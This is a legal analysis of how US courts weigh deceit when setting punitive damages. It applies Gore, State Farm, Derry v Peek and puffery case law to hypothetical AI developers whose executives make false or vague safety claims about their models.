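# When AI Developers' Safety Claims Contradict What They Know: Deceit and Punitive Damages

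## What is the deceit factor in punitive damages, and is it the gravest?

Punitive damages are money that an American court can order a defendant to pay on top of compensatory damages, which cover the harm the plaintiff suffered. Their purpose is to punish the defendant and deter others from similar conduct. Most civil suits do not result in punitive damages. According to CALI's *Punitive Damages*, a chapter in an open torts textbook, the conduct must be reprehensible, not merely unreasonable.

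When a jury awards punitive damages, judges can review the amount. Among other things, they consider whether the harm came from "intentional malice, trickery, or deceit" or from mere accident. Lawyers have a new use for this deceit factor in claims that AI developers assured the public, users or a regulator that their systems were safe when their own staff or records indicated otherwise. Most of these claims are untested. Courts would apply law from older disputes, chiefly one over a repainted car and one over a car insurer.

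### Why the Constitution limits the punishment

The Due Process Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to take a person's property without due process of law. In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003), the car insurer's case, Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court's majority that the clause rules out "grossly excessive or arbitrary punishments" in civil cases. Part of the reason is that people should have fair notice of which conduct will be punished and how severe the punishment may be. Kennedy also worried that punitive damages serve the same purposes as criminal penalties without giving defendants the protections of a criminal trial. Juries choose the amount with little guidance, and evidence of a company's wealth may tempt them to punish it for being big.

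Three justices dissented. Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas thought the Constitution sets no limit on the size of these awards. Ruth Bader Ginsburg would have left the matter to the states, and she pointed out that the Court had first struck down a state award as unreasonably large only seven years earlier.

That earlier decision was the U.S. Supreme Court's *BMW of North America, Inc. v. Gore* (1996), which gave reviewing courts three guideposts for deciding whether a punitive award is excessive. The first and most important is reprehensibility, meaning how blameworthy the conduct was. The second is the disparity between the punitive award and the actual or potential harm to the plaintiff, which courts usually express as a ratio of punitive to compensatory damages. The third is the difference between the punitive award and the civil penalties authorized or imposed in comparable cases. Appeal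 courts apply all three without deferring to the trial judge.

Reprehensibility has its own test. The U.S. Supreme Court in *State Farm* told judges to consider five things, in this order:

1. whether the harm was physical as opposed to economic;
2. whether the conduct showed indifference to, or reckless disregard of, the health or safety of others;
3. whether the target was financially vulnerable;
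4. whether the conduct involved repeated actions or was an isolated incident;
5. whether the harm resulted from intentional malice, trickery or deceit, or from mere accident.

Kennedy added that any one factor in the plaintiff's favor "may not be sufficient" to sustain an award, and that the absence of all five makes any award suspect. That wording leaves open that a single factor might be enough in some cases, though it is sometimes read more strictly. Judges should also presume that compensatory damages have already made the plaintiff whole, so punishment needs its own justification.

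The fifth factor counts deceit only if it caused the harm. Kennedy insisted elsewhere in the opinion that a court should punish a defendant for the conduct that hurt the plaintiff, "not for being an unsavory individual or business". On that reasoning, a manufacturer's lies about its ladders would not increase the punitive damages it owed to someone hurt by one of its lawnmowers. The factor also groups malice with deceit, although they are different wrongs. A man who beats a stranger acts with malice but deceives nobody. Anyone who calls the fifth factor the gravest may therefore be thinking of malice, in which case their view would not show that deceit is the gravest.

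### The repainted BMW

In January 1990 Ira Gore, a doctor in Birmingham, Alabama, bought a new BMW for $40,750.88. He drove it for about nine months without noticing anything wrong, then took it to a detailer, who spotted that someone had repainted it. The parties presumed that acid rain had damaged the finish on the way from Germany. Since 1983, BMW's American distributor had followed a nationwide policy of selling a car as new, without telling the dealer about repairs made before delivery, if those repairs cost no more than 3 percent of the car's suggested retail price. Repainting Gore's car had cost $601.37, or about 1.5 percent.

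Gore's expert put the loss in value at $4,000, and Gore showed that BMW had sold 983 refinished cars as new. The jury awarded him $4,000 in compensation and $4 million in punitive damages. Alabama's highest court halved the punitive award because the jury had counted sales in other states. The U.S. Supreme Court, voting 5–4, held that even $2 million was grossly excessive.

Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, found none of the aggravating circumstances associated with especially blameworthy conduct. The harm was purely economic, since the new paint did not affect the car's safety or performance. About 25 states had laws on disclosing such repairs, the strictest of which set the threshold at 3 percent. An executive could reasonably have read those laws as permission not to disclose repairs below that threshold. BMW had also not continued the practice after a court told it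 to stop; after the $4 million verdict, it began disclosing every repair nationwide.

Stevens found "no deliberate false statements" in the record, no active misconduct and no attempt to hide evidence of a bad motive. He accepted the jury's finding that BMW had suppressed a material fact that Alabama law required it to disclose. But he wrote that omitting a material fact may be less reprehensible than making a deliberate false statement, particularly where the defendant has a good-faith basis for thinking it has no duty to disclose.

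The jury had already found BMW liable for "gross, oppressive or malicious" fraud. Under Alabama law, that finding made punitive damages available but did not settle how large they should be. When the case went back to the state court, the Supreme Court of Alabama's *BMW of North America, Inc. v. Gore* (1997) quoted the state statute, which requires stronger proof than civil cases usually need that a defendant "consciously or deliberately engaged in oppression, fraud, wantonness, or malice". The statute defines fraud to include concealing a material fact as well as misrepresenting one outright. BMW's silence, under a policy that it could defend in good faith, counted for little in setting the amount. The Alabama judges agreed that the conduct deserved some punishment, but far less than $2 million, and cut the punitive award to $50,000, according to the Federalist Society, an association of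 conservative and libertarian lawyers.

Winning on fraud therefore does not automatically establish the deceit factor, or at least does not give it much weight. The factor depends on whether the defendant said something false or only kept quiet, and whether it had an honest reason for keeping quiet.

### The insurer's false assurances

The second case involved an affirmative falsehood, which *Gore* did not. In 1981 Curtis Campbell pulled out to pass six vans on a two-lane highway in Utah. Todd Ospital, coming the other way, swerved to avoid him, lost control and hit a car driven by Robert Slusher. Ospital died, and Slusher was permanently disabled. Investigators and witnesses soon agreed that Campbell's unsafe pass had caused the crash.

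His insurer, State Farm, contested liability anyway. It rejected offers to settle both claims for the policy limit of $50,000 and ignored the advice of one of its own investigators. It told Campbell and his wife that their assets were safe, they had no liability, State Farm would represent their interests, and they did not need their own lawyer. A jury then found Campbell entirely at fault, and the judgment against him came to $185,849. State Farm at first refused to pay the $135,849 above the policy limit, and its lawyer suggested that the couple put for-sale signs on their property. State Farm eventually paid the whole judgment, but the Campbells still sued it for bad faith, fraud and intentional infliction of emotional distress.

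State Farm called its decision to go to trial an honest mistake. The Campbells responded with evidence that the decision was part of a national scheme to cap payouts. The jury awarded them $2.6 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut these to $1 million and $25 million, but the Utah Supreme Court reinstated the $145 million. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three, and Justice Kennedy called the case "neither close nor difficult".

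Kennedy noted the trial court's finding that State Farm employees had altered company records to make Campbell look less culpable, and he wrote that the company "amplified the harm" by first assuring the couple that their assets would be safe. He therefore accepted that some punitive damages were proper. But he never went through the five factors one at a time or said how heavily the deceit should weigh. He described the conduct as a whole only by saying that it "merits no praise" and was reprehensible enough for "a more modest punishment". Since the Campbells had suffered no physical injury and only minor economic loss, he thought the facts would probably justify a punitive award near the $1 million in compensation. He excluded much of the evidence about the national scheme because it concerned other kinds of insurance claim in other states and was unrelated to what had happened to the Campbells.

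Ginsburg's dissent describes the lying in much more detail. According to the trial testimony she relied on, a State Farm manager told Ray Summers, the adjuster on the Campbell file, to write that the dead man had been speeding to see a pregnant girlfriend, who did not exist. A superintendent ordered Summers to rewrite the parts of his report that said Campbell was probably at fault. In a handbook, the company instructed adjusters to pad files with self-serving documents and leave out their assessments of the customer's exposure. While the Campbells' suit was pending, an in-house lawyer told Utah managers to search their offices and destroy old manuals and memos. Ginsburg did not see how a court could treat the policy behind this conduct as irrelevant to the Campbells' injury when the company's defense was that it had made an honest mistake.

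The Utah court then had to set a new award. Nehring (2004), in *Campbell v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company*, considered all five factors, which Kennedy had not done. On the fifth, he relied on the invented girlfriend and concluded that the Campbells' suffering was "no mere accident". He also found the other four against State Farm, some of them by a generous reading. The second factor concerns health and safety, for example, and Nehring found it met by reckless disregard for the couple's peace of mind. He judged the behavior "several degrees more offensive" than the federal justices had, and his court awarded $9,018,780.75, nine times the compensation. Because all five factors counted against State Farm, we can't tell how much of the award was for the deceit.

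### Where deceit ranks

*Gore* ranks deceit above negligence but below violence, which only partly supports the lawyers and commentators who sometimes call deceit the worst thing a defendant can have against it. Justice Stevens, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, ranked nonviolent crimes below crimes marked by violence or the threat of it, and then wrote that "trickery and deceit" are more reprehensible than negligence. He also recalled that intentional malice had been the decisive element for Justice Kennedy in an earlier case, *TXO v. Alliance*.

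Dunham (2003), in *Applying Constitutional Limits on Punitive Damages to Franchise Disputes*, a column written for franchise lawyers just after *State Farm*, set out a longer ranking. His "hierarchy of reprehensibility" puts violence and threats of bodily harm first, reckless disregard for health and safety second, affirmative acts of trickery and deceit third, and omissions and mere negligence last. He added that even fraud ranks relatively low if it causes only economic loss. Some judges have reasoned in the same terms. In litigation over threats against abortion providers, the trial court placed threats of violence at the top of the hierarchy, according to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Planned Parenthood of Columbia/Willamette Inc*.

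Dunham went too far in writing that the Supreme Court had "established" this order. In his own footnote, he credits the phrase to a 2001 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which had borrowed it from a trial court in Illinois. In *Gore*, Stevens made three comparisons: violence is worse than nonviolence, deceit is worse than negligence, and a deliberate false statement may be worse than an omission. He did not compare a lie with reckless disregard of safety, the one comparison that would place deceit third. Kennedy listed five factors in *State Farm* but gave them no weights. Their order alone cannot be a ranking, since few people would say that targeting a poor customer is worse than deliberately defrauding one.

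Case outcomes fit Dunham's ladder better than the text does. State Farm had lied to its customers and altered its files, yet the justices thought punitive damages about equal to compensatory damages would probably be enough. In *Tony Gullo Motors I, L.P. v. Chapa* (2006), a buyer sued a car dealer for fraud, among other claims, over a Toyota Highlander that cost her $30,207.38. The Supreme Court of Texas held that $125,000 in exemplary damages, the Texas name for punitive damages, exceeded the constitutional limit. The same court later heard the case of a rancher who had taken a neighbor's cattle and whose side had tampered with photographs and threatened a witness. According to the law firm Liskow, the judges thought even a 4:1 ratio was a stretch because it would leave no room for heavier punishment in cases of death or grievous injury.

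In all three cases the plaintiffs had lost money, property or peace of mind, and nobody had suffered bodily harm. The results therefore show only that courts punish deceit modestly when the injury is of that kind. Ranking deceit against recklessness would require comparing the two where the injury is the same, and these cases don't provide that comparison.

Suppose two families each lose a kitchen to a faulty heater. One manufacturer never tested its heaters, though it knew that such heaters can catch fire. The other tested its heaters, saw them burn, and printed on the box that they were safe. The second company seems at least as blameworthy as the first, and the best case for treating deceit as the gravest factor starts from that intuition. *Punishment and Blame for Culpable Indifference* (Simons 2014) sets out the order in which criminal lawyers commonly rank states of mind: purpose to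 cause harm, then knowledge that harm is very likely, then recklessness, then negligence. Because a lie is intentional, someone who tells one seems to belong near the top of this ranking.

Deceit is also grave because it takes away the victim's chance to respond to a danger. People can often protect themselves from a danger they know about, or at least decide whether to run the risk. A false assurance prevents this, and it works best on those careful enough to ask. The Campbells, for example, needed independent advice because they faced a likely judgment far beyond their insurance, but their insurer told them they did not need a lawyer. Deceit can also hide the wrong after the fact, and *Gore* allows a higher ratio of punitive to compensatory damages where an injury is hard to detect.

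Both arguments have a weak point. The ladder that Simons describes ranks a person's attitude to the *harm*, and an intention to deceive is not an intention to injure. The heater company may have lied while hoping that no house would burn. Its attitude toward the fire was reckless, or perhaps knowing, so it may rank no higher on that ladder than a company that sold the same heater and kept silent. The value of the victim's lost chance of self-protection depends on the danger the victim faced. If BMW had sworn to Gore that his paint was original, that would have been a deliberate lie and worse than what it did, but he would have lost only a little of the car's value. The gravity of a lie depends heavily on the danger it conceals, which is a good reason to doubt that deceit outranks danger in general.

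A single national ranking of blameworthy conduct is also unlikely. Nehring observed that the U.S. Supreme Court had declined to place State Farm's conduct at a particular point on the scale. He argued that it could not have done so consistently, because if each state may decide what is unlawful, each may also decide how blameworthy it is. Alabama's statute makes fraud and wantonness equal grounds for punitive damages, and defines wantonness to include reckless or conscious disregard of others' safety.

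Alabama's courts also had their own test before *Gore*, which considers the two wrongs together. Judges weigh the defendant's awareness of a hazard and, in the Supreme Court of Alabama's 1997 restatement, "any concealment or 'cover-up' of that hazard". If an AI developer knew of a danger, told users there was none, and someone was physically harmed as a result, the plaintiff could invoke the first, second and fifth factors with much the same evidence, and it would hardly matter which ranks highest. The ranking would matter more to a plaintiff who had lost only money, because the lie might be almost the only wrong that plaintiff could show, and under *State Farm* one factor may not be enough.

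## What separates a lie from recklessness, carelessness and honest error?

To prove deceit, a plaintiff must show that whoever vouched for the model did not honestly believe what they said. Lawyers call this required state of mind scienter. Justice Kennedy did not define deceit in *State Farm*, so the natural source for a definition is the civil wrong of fraudulent misrepresentation, also called deceit. Its elements vary slightly by state. Open Casebook's *Misrepresentation* reprints a Nebraska opinion with a typical list. The defendant must have stated something untrue as fact, either knowing it was untrue or speaking recklessly, and must have intended the other party to act on it. The other party must have relied on the statement and suffered harm as a result.

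Suppose the chief executive of an AI developer announces: "This model was thoroughly tested before release." Suppose also that readers take her to mean that the testing was enough to find any serious danger, and that it was not. (Whether such a phrase is definite enough to be false is a separate problem, and so is whose knowledge counts as the company's.) The announcement is equally false in each of these four versions, and only her state of mind differs:

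- (a) She knows that her staff cut the testing short and that it was not thorough.
- (b) She never asked what testing they had done.
- (c) She read a report that the testing was complete and believed it, but the report was mistaken.
- (d) She knew what testing they had done. The testers thought it was too little, and she honestly thought it was enough.

### Honest belief and the tramway prospectus

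The standard definition of scienter comes from an English lawsuit over a tramway company's prospectus. In February 1883 the directors of the company, in Plymouth, issued a prospectus saying that an Act of Parliament gave it the right to use steam power instead of horses. The Act allowed steam only with the consent of the Board of Trade, a government department. Sir Henry Peek bought shares. The Board then refused consent for most of the line, the company failed, and Peek sued the five directors for deceit. The trial judge believed the directors' testimony that they had thought the statement was true. The Court of Appeal held them liable anyway, because they had no reasonable grounds for that belief.

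In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the House of Lords restored the trial judge's decision. Lord Herschell, whose opinion the other judges largely adopted, wrote that a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker makes it knowingly, "without belief in its truth", or recklessly, "careless whether it be true or false". He treated recklessness as a form of lacking belief, since a person who does not care whether a statement is true cannot really believe it. An honest belief is therefore a complete defense to deceit, even if the speaker formed it carelessly. Someone who knowingly says something false commits fraud whatever their motive, even if they never meant to cheat anyone. Not all American courts have followed this rule. The Nebraska judges noted that some of their own decisions also required an "intent to deceive" and others did not.

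Defendants cannot avoid liability simply by swearing that they were sincere. Herschell thought a court should ask whether a reasonable person with the same knowledge, and the same means of finding out more, would have been likely to hold the belief. If the belief had no foundation at all, that alone might convince a court that the defendant had not really held it. An unreasonable belief can therefore be strong evidence of fraud, though holding one is not itself fraud. Herschell also wrote that a man who "shut his eyes to the facts, or purposely abstained from inquiring into them" was as fraudulent as one who knew the truth.

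The directors passed this test for fairly specific reasons. Four of them had improperly taken money from the company's promoters, which made Herschell suspicious. But the fifth, a barrister named Wilde, had taken none and had believed the same thing. A general who reported on the tramway to the Board of Trade obviously knew what the Act said, and he too had written that it gave the company authority to use mechanical power. Lord Halsbury agreed to the result but was less comfortable with it. He would have liked to hear from the person who drafted the prospectus and to know what the directors had discussed when its wording changed.

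American law has refined Herschell's definition. The American Law Institute, an organization of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of the law called Restatements, which courts often follow. Gergen's *A Wrong Turn in the Law of Deceit* (2018) sets out the rule from section 526 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977). A misrepresentation is fraudulent if the speaker knows or believes that things are not as he says. It is also fraudulent if he knows that he is less confident than he states or implies, or that he lacks the basis he states or implies. Gergen points out that in all three cases the speaker must be aware of what is false or misleading in the statement.

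The rule about a missing basis goes somewhat further than Herschell's. A speaker may sincerely believe a statement and still commit fraud if it implies a check that he knows he never made. This matters for claims about testing because they describe how the developer came to think its model was safe. An executive may be sure that a model is harmless and still lie about how it was tested.

The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc.* (2023) that the test is the speaker's own belief. Whistleblowers accused two pharmacy chains of overcharging public health programs by reporting their higher retail prices as "usual and customary" while offering many customers discounts. An appeals court had ruled for the chains because someone could reasonably have read "usual and customary" their way. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for a unanimous Court, held that what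 counted was what the chains themselves believed when they submitted the claims, not what someone else might have believed or what the chains came to think afterwards. The Court sent the cases back without deciding whether the chains had lied.

*Supervalu* was about the False Claims Act, a federal statute on fraud against the government, but Thomas found that the statute's definition of knowledge largely follows the common law of fraud, so the reasoning should also apply to a developer's announcement. "Thoroughly tested" is at least as ambiguous as "usual and customary". If the chief executive privately thought the testing inadequate, it should be no defense that another executive could have called it thorough in good faith.

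### The same announcement in four states of mind

The executive who knows that her staff cut the testing short, and that it was not thorough, is lying in the ordinary sense. The best evidence would be a message, dated before the announcement, telling her which tests her staff had dropped and why those tests mattered. A private account that contradicted the public one, such as telling her board that the safety work was unfinished, would be almost as good. Drafts of the announcement, a kind of evidence Lord Halsbury did not have in *Derry*, would also help, especially if they showed that she added the word "thoroughly" herself after hearing about the dropped tests. Her likely defense is that the remaining tests were enough, which would make the case about an honest disagreement.

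The executive who never asked is harder to classify, because it depends on why she didn't ask. If she suspects that the testing went badly and avoids anyone who could tell her, Herschell would have called that fraud. Thomas in *Supervalu* described it as deliberate ignorance, which means being aware of a substantial risk that a statement is false and intentionally avoiding the steps that would confirm it. If she simply assumes that her staff did their jobs, she probably has an honest belief under *Derry*, even though she was careless in forming it.

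Under the Restatement, even the trusting executive may be liable for fraud. A chief executive who announces that a model was thoroughly tested arguably implies that she has some information about the tests, and she knows she has none. Open Casebook's *Issues Related to Bargaining Process* reprints a case about a vacation resort with a similar rule, that it is fraud to assert a fact as of one's own knowledge "without knowing whether it is true or false". Much would depend on whether she seemed to be speaking from her own knowledge. To tell the two executives apart, a plaintiff would look for unopened warnings, a sudden end to a habit of asking for test results, or an instruction to the testers not to put their findings in writing.

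The executive who believed a mistaken report has not committed deceit. Moore, one of the tramway directors, was in much the same position, since he had relied on what the company's solicitors told the board. If the executive had good reason to distrust the report, she may be liable for negligent misrepresentation, a lesser wrong. Under *Christiansen v. Roddy*, a California case about an appraiser's valuation of a packing plant, negligent misrepresentation means making an untrue statement without reasonable grounds for believing it, whatever the speaker believed. The main evidence would be the report, its date and anything in it that should have worried her. What she did after learning of the mistake would also matter. If she then repeated the announcement, she would be making a new statement that she did not believe.

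The executive who disagreed with her testers is the most likely to divide a jury. If she really thought the testing was enough, she was wrong but honest, much like Wilde, who knew the Board of Trade's consent was necessary but thought the company had in practice already obtained it. Reasons that answered the testers' objections would support her if she wrote them down before the release, but not if they first appeared after someone sued. Agreement from outside experts who had looked at the same results would also help her.

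*Echeverria v. Johnson & Johnson*, a California appeal decided in 2019, shows that an honest scientific dispute can protect a company from punitive damages. Eva Echeverria had used talcum powder for more than 40 years and developed ovarian cancer. The appeal judges thought there was enough evidence for a jury to find that talc had caused it, but they agreed with the trial judge that she could not have punitive damages. A Johnson & Johnson company knew of studies linking talc to ovarian cancer and had responded mainly by attacking them. But the science was unsettled, and the company's criticisms largely matched those of outside bodies such as the U.S. Food and Drug Administration. There was also no evidence that the company knew of any danger other scientists could not have learned about.

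The issue in *Echeverria* was disregard for safety, not whether anyone had lied, so the case helps the disagreeing executive only by analogy. An AI developer may also find it harder to make the same argument, because its testers' results are often confidential, in which case it has information about the danger that outsiders lack. Customers can read published studies that a company disputes, but if the only evidence is internal, the public hears just one side of the disagreement.

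A plaintiff may never reach this evidence, however. Gergen says American courts dismissed most of the lawsuits that graduates brought against lower-ranked law schools over misleading employment statistics. The courts thought it unreasonable to have relied on the statistics, so they dismissed the cases before the graduates could demand documents. Gergen objects that this lets a fraudster escape by persuading a judge that a reasonable person would not have believed him. If a judge thought the same about a slogan on an AI developer's website, nobody would find out which of the four executives had written it.

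### Reckless about the truth, or about safety

In the law of deceit, a reckless speaker ignores the risk that a statement is false, while the second reprehensibility factor concerns the risk that somebody will get hurt. Gergen quotes a draft of the newest Restatement that defines the recklessness needed for fraud as "conscious disregard of a risk that a statement is false". The two are easy to confuse because this wording is so close to "conscious disregard of safety".

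A developer can consciously disregard safety without making a false statement, for example by releasing a model without comment after testers warn that it gives dangerous medical advice. The jury found recklessness of this general kind in the litigation over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, which reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Exxon Shipping v. Baker* (2008).

Deceit does not require that anyone be put in danger. In *Simon v. San Paolo* (California Supreme Court, 2005), King, an agent for the seller of an office building, made promises to a buyer in a letter of intent that he did not mean to keep, but no one's health or safety was at risk. Even an executive who deliberately avoided asking about the testing may have been reckless only about the truth. If nothing suggested to her that this particular model was dangerous, she was not "aware of the probable dangerous consequences" of releasing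 it, which is how the California court explained conscious disregard.

The same events can support charges of both lying and disregard for safety. Suppose the testers tell the chief executive that they have not finished checking the medical advice, and that what they have seen so far could kill someone. She releases the model anyway and announces that it was thoroughly tested. A patient reads the announcement, trusts the advice and is injured. Releasing the model showed disregard for safety, and the announcement was a lie that denied the patient the chance to be careful.

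### What California and Florida require before punishing

Neither state allows punitive damages for carelessness alone. In California the plaintiff must prove "oppression, fraud, or malice" by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual civil one of more likely than not. California Civil Code section 3294 defines the three terms as follows:

- *Malice* is conduct that the defendant intends to cause injury to the plaintiff. It is also "despicable conduct" carried on "with a willful and conscious disregard of the rights or safety of others".
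- *Oppression* is despicable conduct that puts a person through "cruel and unjust hardship" in conscious disregard of that person's rights.
- *Fraud* is "intentional misrepresentation, deceit, or concealment of a material fact known to the defendant". The defendant must also intend to deprive someone of property or legal rights, or to cause injury in some other way.

Section 3294 defines fraud more narrowly than *Derry* did. Herschell thought motive irrelevant, but the section requires an intention to deprive or injure. It also refers to an intentional misrepresentation, which fits a knowing lie better than a failure to ask. An executive who never asked might therefore owe compensation for deceit without having committed fraud as punitive damages require. Her victim could still argue malice, but would have to show that her conduct was despicable, which the *Echeverria* court took to mean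 conduct that "ordinary decent people" would look down on and despise.

The higher standard of proof can affect the outcome of a case. In *McNeal v. Whittaker* (2022), a man developed mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos, after using Old Spice powder for years. The company that had supplied talc containing asbestos for the powder accepted the jury's finding of negligence. A California appeals court still reversed the punitive award, because the evidence did not show that any officer, director or managing agent had acted with malice, oppression or fraud.

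Florida's punitive damages statute, *Pleading in civil actions; claim for punitive damages* (2024), also requires clear and convincing evidence, but it does not list fraud as a separate ground. The plaintiff must prove intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Intentional misconduct means that the defendant knew the conduct was wrongful and that injury or damage to the plaintiff was highly probable, and went ahead anyway. Gross negligence is much more serious than ordinary negligence, and means conduct so reckless or careless that it amounts to a "conscious disregard or indifference to the life, safety, or rights" of the people exposed to it.

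A lie can satisfy either Florida definition, but only if the liar knew or ignored its likely consequences. The executive who knew that her staff had cut the testing short must also have known that harm was highly probable, or have shown conscious disregard or indifference toward the people at risk. In California, a plaintiff could instead rely on the lie and the intention behind it. But Florida's reference to indifference may make it easier to win punitive damages against an executive who never asked about the testing.

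Florida plaintiffs also may not ask for punitive damages in their complaint until they can point to a reasonable evidentiary basis for them. A Florida appeal court, in an opinion on FindLaw, repeated an earlier description of the trial judge as a "gatekeeper". Plaintiffs can first get documents from the defendant while suing for compensation. But someone who has only the announcement, and no evidence of what the executive knew, will have trouble meeting this requirement.

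### Counting the same conduct twice

If a plaintiff proves both disregard for safety and deceit, it is fair to count both against the developer, because it could have held the model back and it could have told the truth about the tests. One way to check that the wrongs are separate is to ask whether the release showed disregard for safety even ignoring the announcement, and whether the announcement was a lie even ignoring the danger.

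Counting both deceit and indifference to safety is unfair if one charge has no support of its own. Suppose nothing shows that anyone at the company knew of a danger, and the plaintiff argues that lying about safety tests is itself indifference to safety. A judge who accepted this argument and also counted the lie as deceit would punish one wrong twice. Conversely, a plaintiff who can prove only that a company sold something it knew to be dangerous may call its silence "trickery". That argument is more convincing if the company took steps to hide the danger, since concealment can be a form of fraud, but a bare failure to warn adds little to the charge that the company ignored the risk.

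*Simon* raises another kind of double counting, between the decision to allow punitive damages and the decision about their size. The fifth reprehensibility factor contrasts deceit with "mere accident". The California Supreme Court said this contrast is "of little value" in California, because accidental harm never leads to punitive damages there. If deceit counted heavily just for not being an accident, the plaintiff would get credit twice for proving the minimum required for any punitive award.

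The court did count the factor against the seller, but for more specific reasons. King had intended to injure the buyer's rights, rather than merely being indifferent to them, and he had made false promises rather than staying silent. But the other four factors did not count against the seller. The judges thought the case involved "relatively low culpability" among cases that qualify for punitive damages at all, and they held that $1.7 million in punitive damages was grossly excessive for a $5,000 loss. On the same reasoning, an executive who lied to win customers should fare worse than one who avoided looking at the test results, even if a jury found that both had committed fraud.

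### Deception without deceit

State attorneys general often sue companies under consumer-protection statutes, which forbid unfair or deceptive business practices. Under many of these statutes, a practice can be deceptive if it was likely to mislead consumers, even if the company did not intend to mislead them. All four executives made the same false announcement, so all four could have broken such a law, including the one who believed a mistaken report. A court can therefore find a company's statement deceptive without deciding what the speaker believed.

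A "willful" violation of the law is not always an intentional one. The Florida Statutes' *Civil penalty* (2023) allows the state to collect up to $10,000 for each willful violation of its consumer-protection law, and it counts a violation as willful if the person "knew or should have known" that the conduct was unfair or deceptive. An executive who honestly believed a report that she should have questioned could therefore be a willful violator in Florida, although under *Derry* she would not have committed fraud. If the Florida complaint over OpenAI's ChatGPT led to such a penalty, that alone would not show that anyone at the company had lied.

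A court's more specific finding that an executive actually knew the announcement was false would be more useful, because deceit requires the same state of mind. Someone seeking punitive damages might still have to prove that knowledge again. Civil courts usually decide facts on the balance of probabilities, which is a lower standard than the clear and convincing evidence that California and Florida both require.

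## When is a statement about safety definite enough to be false?

The chief executive who announced that her model was "thoroughly tested" can have lied only if those words meant something definite. "Tested" is definite, because her staff either ran tests or did not, but "thoroughly" is a judgment on which two honest engineers could disagree. Much of what companies say about safety is vaguer still, and their lawyers usually argue that it was puffery, meaning praise too vague or promotional for a reasonable person to rely on. If a judge agrees, the speaker's private beliefs no longer matter.

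### From slogans to checkable claims

Courts mainly ask whether anyone could check the statement. Investors once sued Ford for praising the quality of its products without disclosing the danger of Explorers fitted with certain tires. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the federal appeals court that heard the case described puffery as including "generalized statements of optimism that are not capable of objective verification". Judging by decisions in other industries, typical statements about AI safety would probably fare as follows:

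| Statement | What would show it was false | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| "Safety is core to our mission" | Almost nothing | Puffery, unless the context ties it to facts |
| "Built with safety in mind" | Proof that nobody considered safety | Usually puffery |
| "Our safest model yet" | Worse results than an earlier model on the developer's own safety tests | Uncertain |
| "We believe this model is safe to release" | Proof that the speaker did not believe it | Opinion, which can still mislead |
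| "Tested by outside experts before release" | Proof that no outsider tested it, or only did so later | Fact |
| "Monitored at all times" | A single unmonitored afternoon | Fact |

"Monitored at all times" is the riskiest of these for a developer, although the parties could still dispute which systems it covered and what counts as monitoring. "Built with safety in mind" is nearly useless to a plaintiff, since it would be true of a model whose designers discussed safety once and then ignored it.

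Context can make a slogan more definite. Suppose a parent asks a company's support line whether its chatbot is suitable for a twelve-year-old, and the reply is "Safety is core to our mission." Most parents would take that as a yes, though nobody would read the same words in a recruitment brochure as a claim about children.

### How judges have sorted corporate safety statements

Most rulings on such language come from lawsuits by investors who say that false assurances inflated a company's share price. These rulings are an imperfect guide to a suit by an injured user, because judges ask what would matter to an investor, and because federal securities law limits investors to their actual losses, so the cases involve no punitive damages. Most of the rulings also came early in the case, when a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so they show which words could support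 a fraud claim but don't settle whether anyone committed fraud.

Massey Energy, a coal company, lost on almost every point. After a fire killed two of its miners in 2006, it told investors that safety was "job one every day" and that it was a "recognized industry leader in safety". It also publicized its rate of injuries that kept miners off work, which it said had fallen to 1.67 in 2009. On April 5, 2010, an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. That September, Massey corrected the 2009 rate to 2.33, about 40 percent higher, and blamed lapses in its reporting procedures. Investors alleged that the company had discouraged injured miners from filing the paperwork. The president of the miners' union had told a Senate committee that a human resources employee would meet injured workers at the hospital and offer them light duty so that nobody had to report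 the injury.

In 2012 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia, in *In re Massey Energy Co. Securities Litigation*, rejected the argument by Massey's lawyers that the slogans were "immaterial puffery". The injury rate was the easier question because the company had admitted the figure was wrong. The judge thought "industry leader" could also be proved false. Regulators publish deaths and citations for every mine, and the investors alleged that Massey had the worst fatality rate in the country. The statements mostly described past achievements and current goals rather than predictions, and Massey had given investors a reason to care about them by saying that a safe mine was a profitable one. No jury decided whether the statements were fraudulent. The court approved a $265 million settlement in June 2014, according to Robbins Geller, a law firm that represents investors.

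Eleven workers died when BP's Macondo well blew out in April 2010 and destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. In 2012 Judge Keith Ellison, in Texas, let investors sue over what BP had said about the rig's safety record and how it could respond to a spill in the Gulf of Mexico, including how many barrels a day it could recover. But according to The Race to the Bottom, a blog on corporate law, he dismissed claims based on general statements about BP's "commitment to safety" and "safety culture" because the investors had not shown in enough detail how those statements were false or misleading.

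One of the slogans was a promise by BP's chief executive, Tony Hayward, to "focus on safety like a laser". Insurance Journal (2012) reported that Ellison cited Hayward's public statements about safety, including that promise, to support an inference that Hayward "was aware of inadequacies" in BP's safety plans. A phrase too vague to be a lie can therefore help prove that the speaker lied about something more definite. An AI executive who often says that she personally follows safety testing will find it harder to claim later that she knew nothing about the results.

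An earlier BP case, over a 2006 pipeline leak in Alaska, contrasts with Massey. BP's chief executive told reporters that the spill had happened despite the company's "world class corrosion monitoring and leak detection systems". According to Crowell & Moring's *Ninth Circuit Sends Warning on 10(b)(5) Consequences of Corporate Environmental Communication*, the Ninth Circuit held that this statement was too general to support a claim but allowed claims over more specific statements about the spill. The results in Massey and the BP case probably differ because "world class" has no agreed measure, whereas mining companies can be ranked on deaths and citations. AI developers have no comparable official ranking, which should make "industry-leading safety" easier to defend as puffery, unless the developer supplies a measure by putting the phrase above a chart comparing its safety scores with its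 competitors'.

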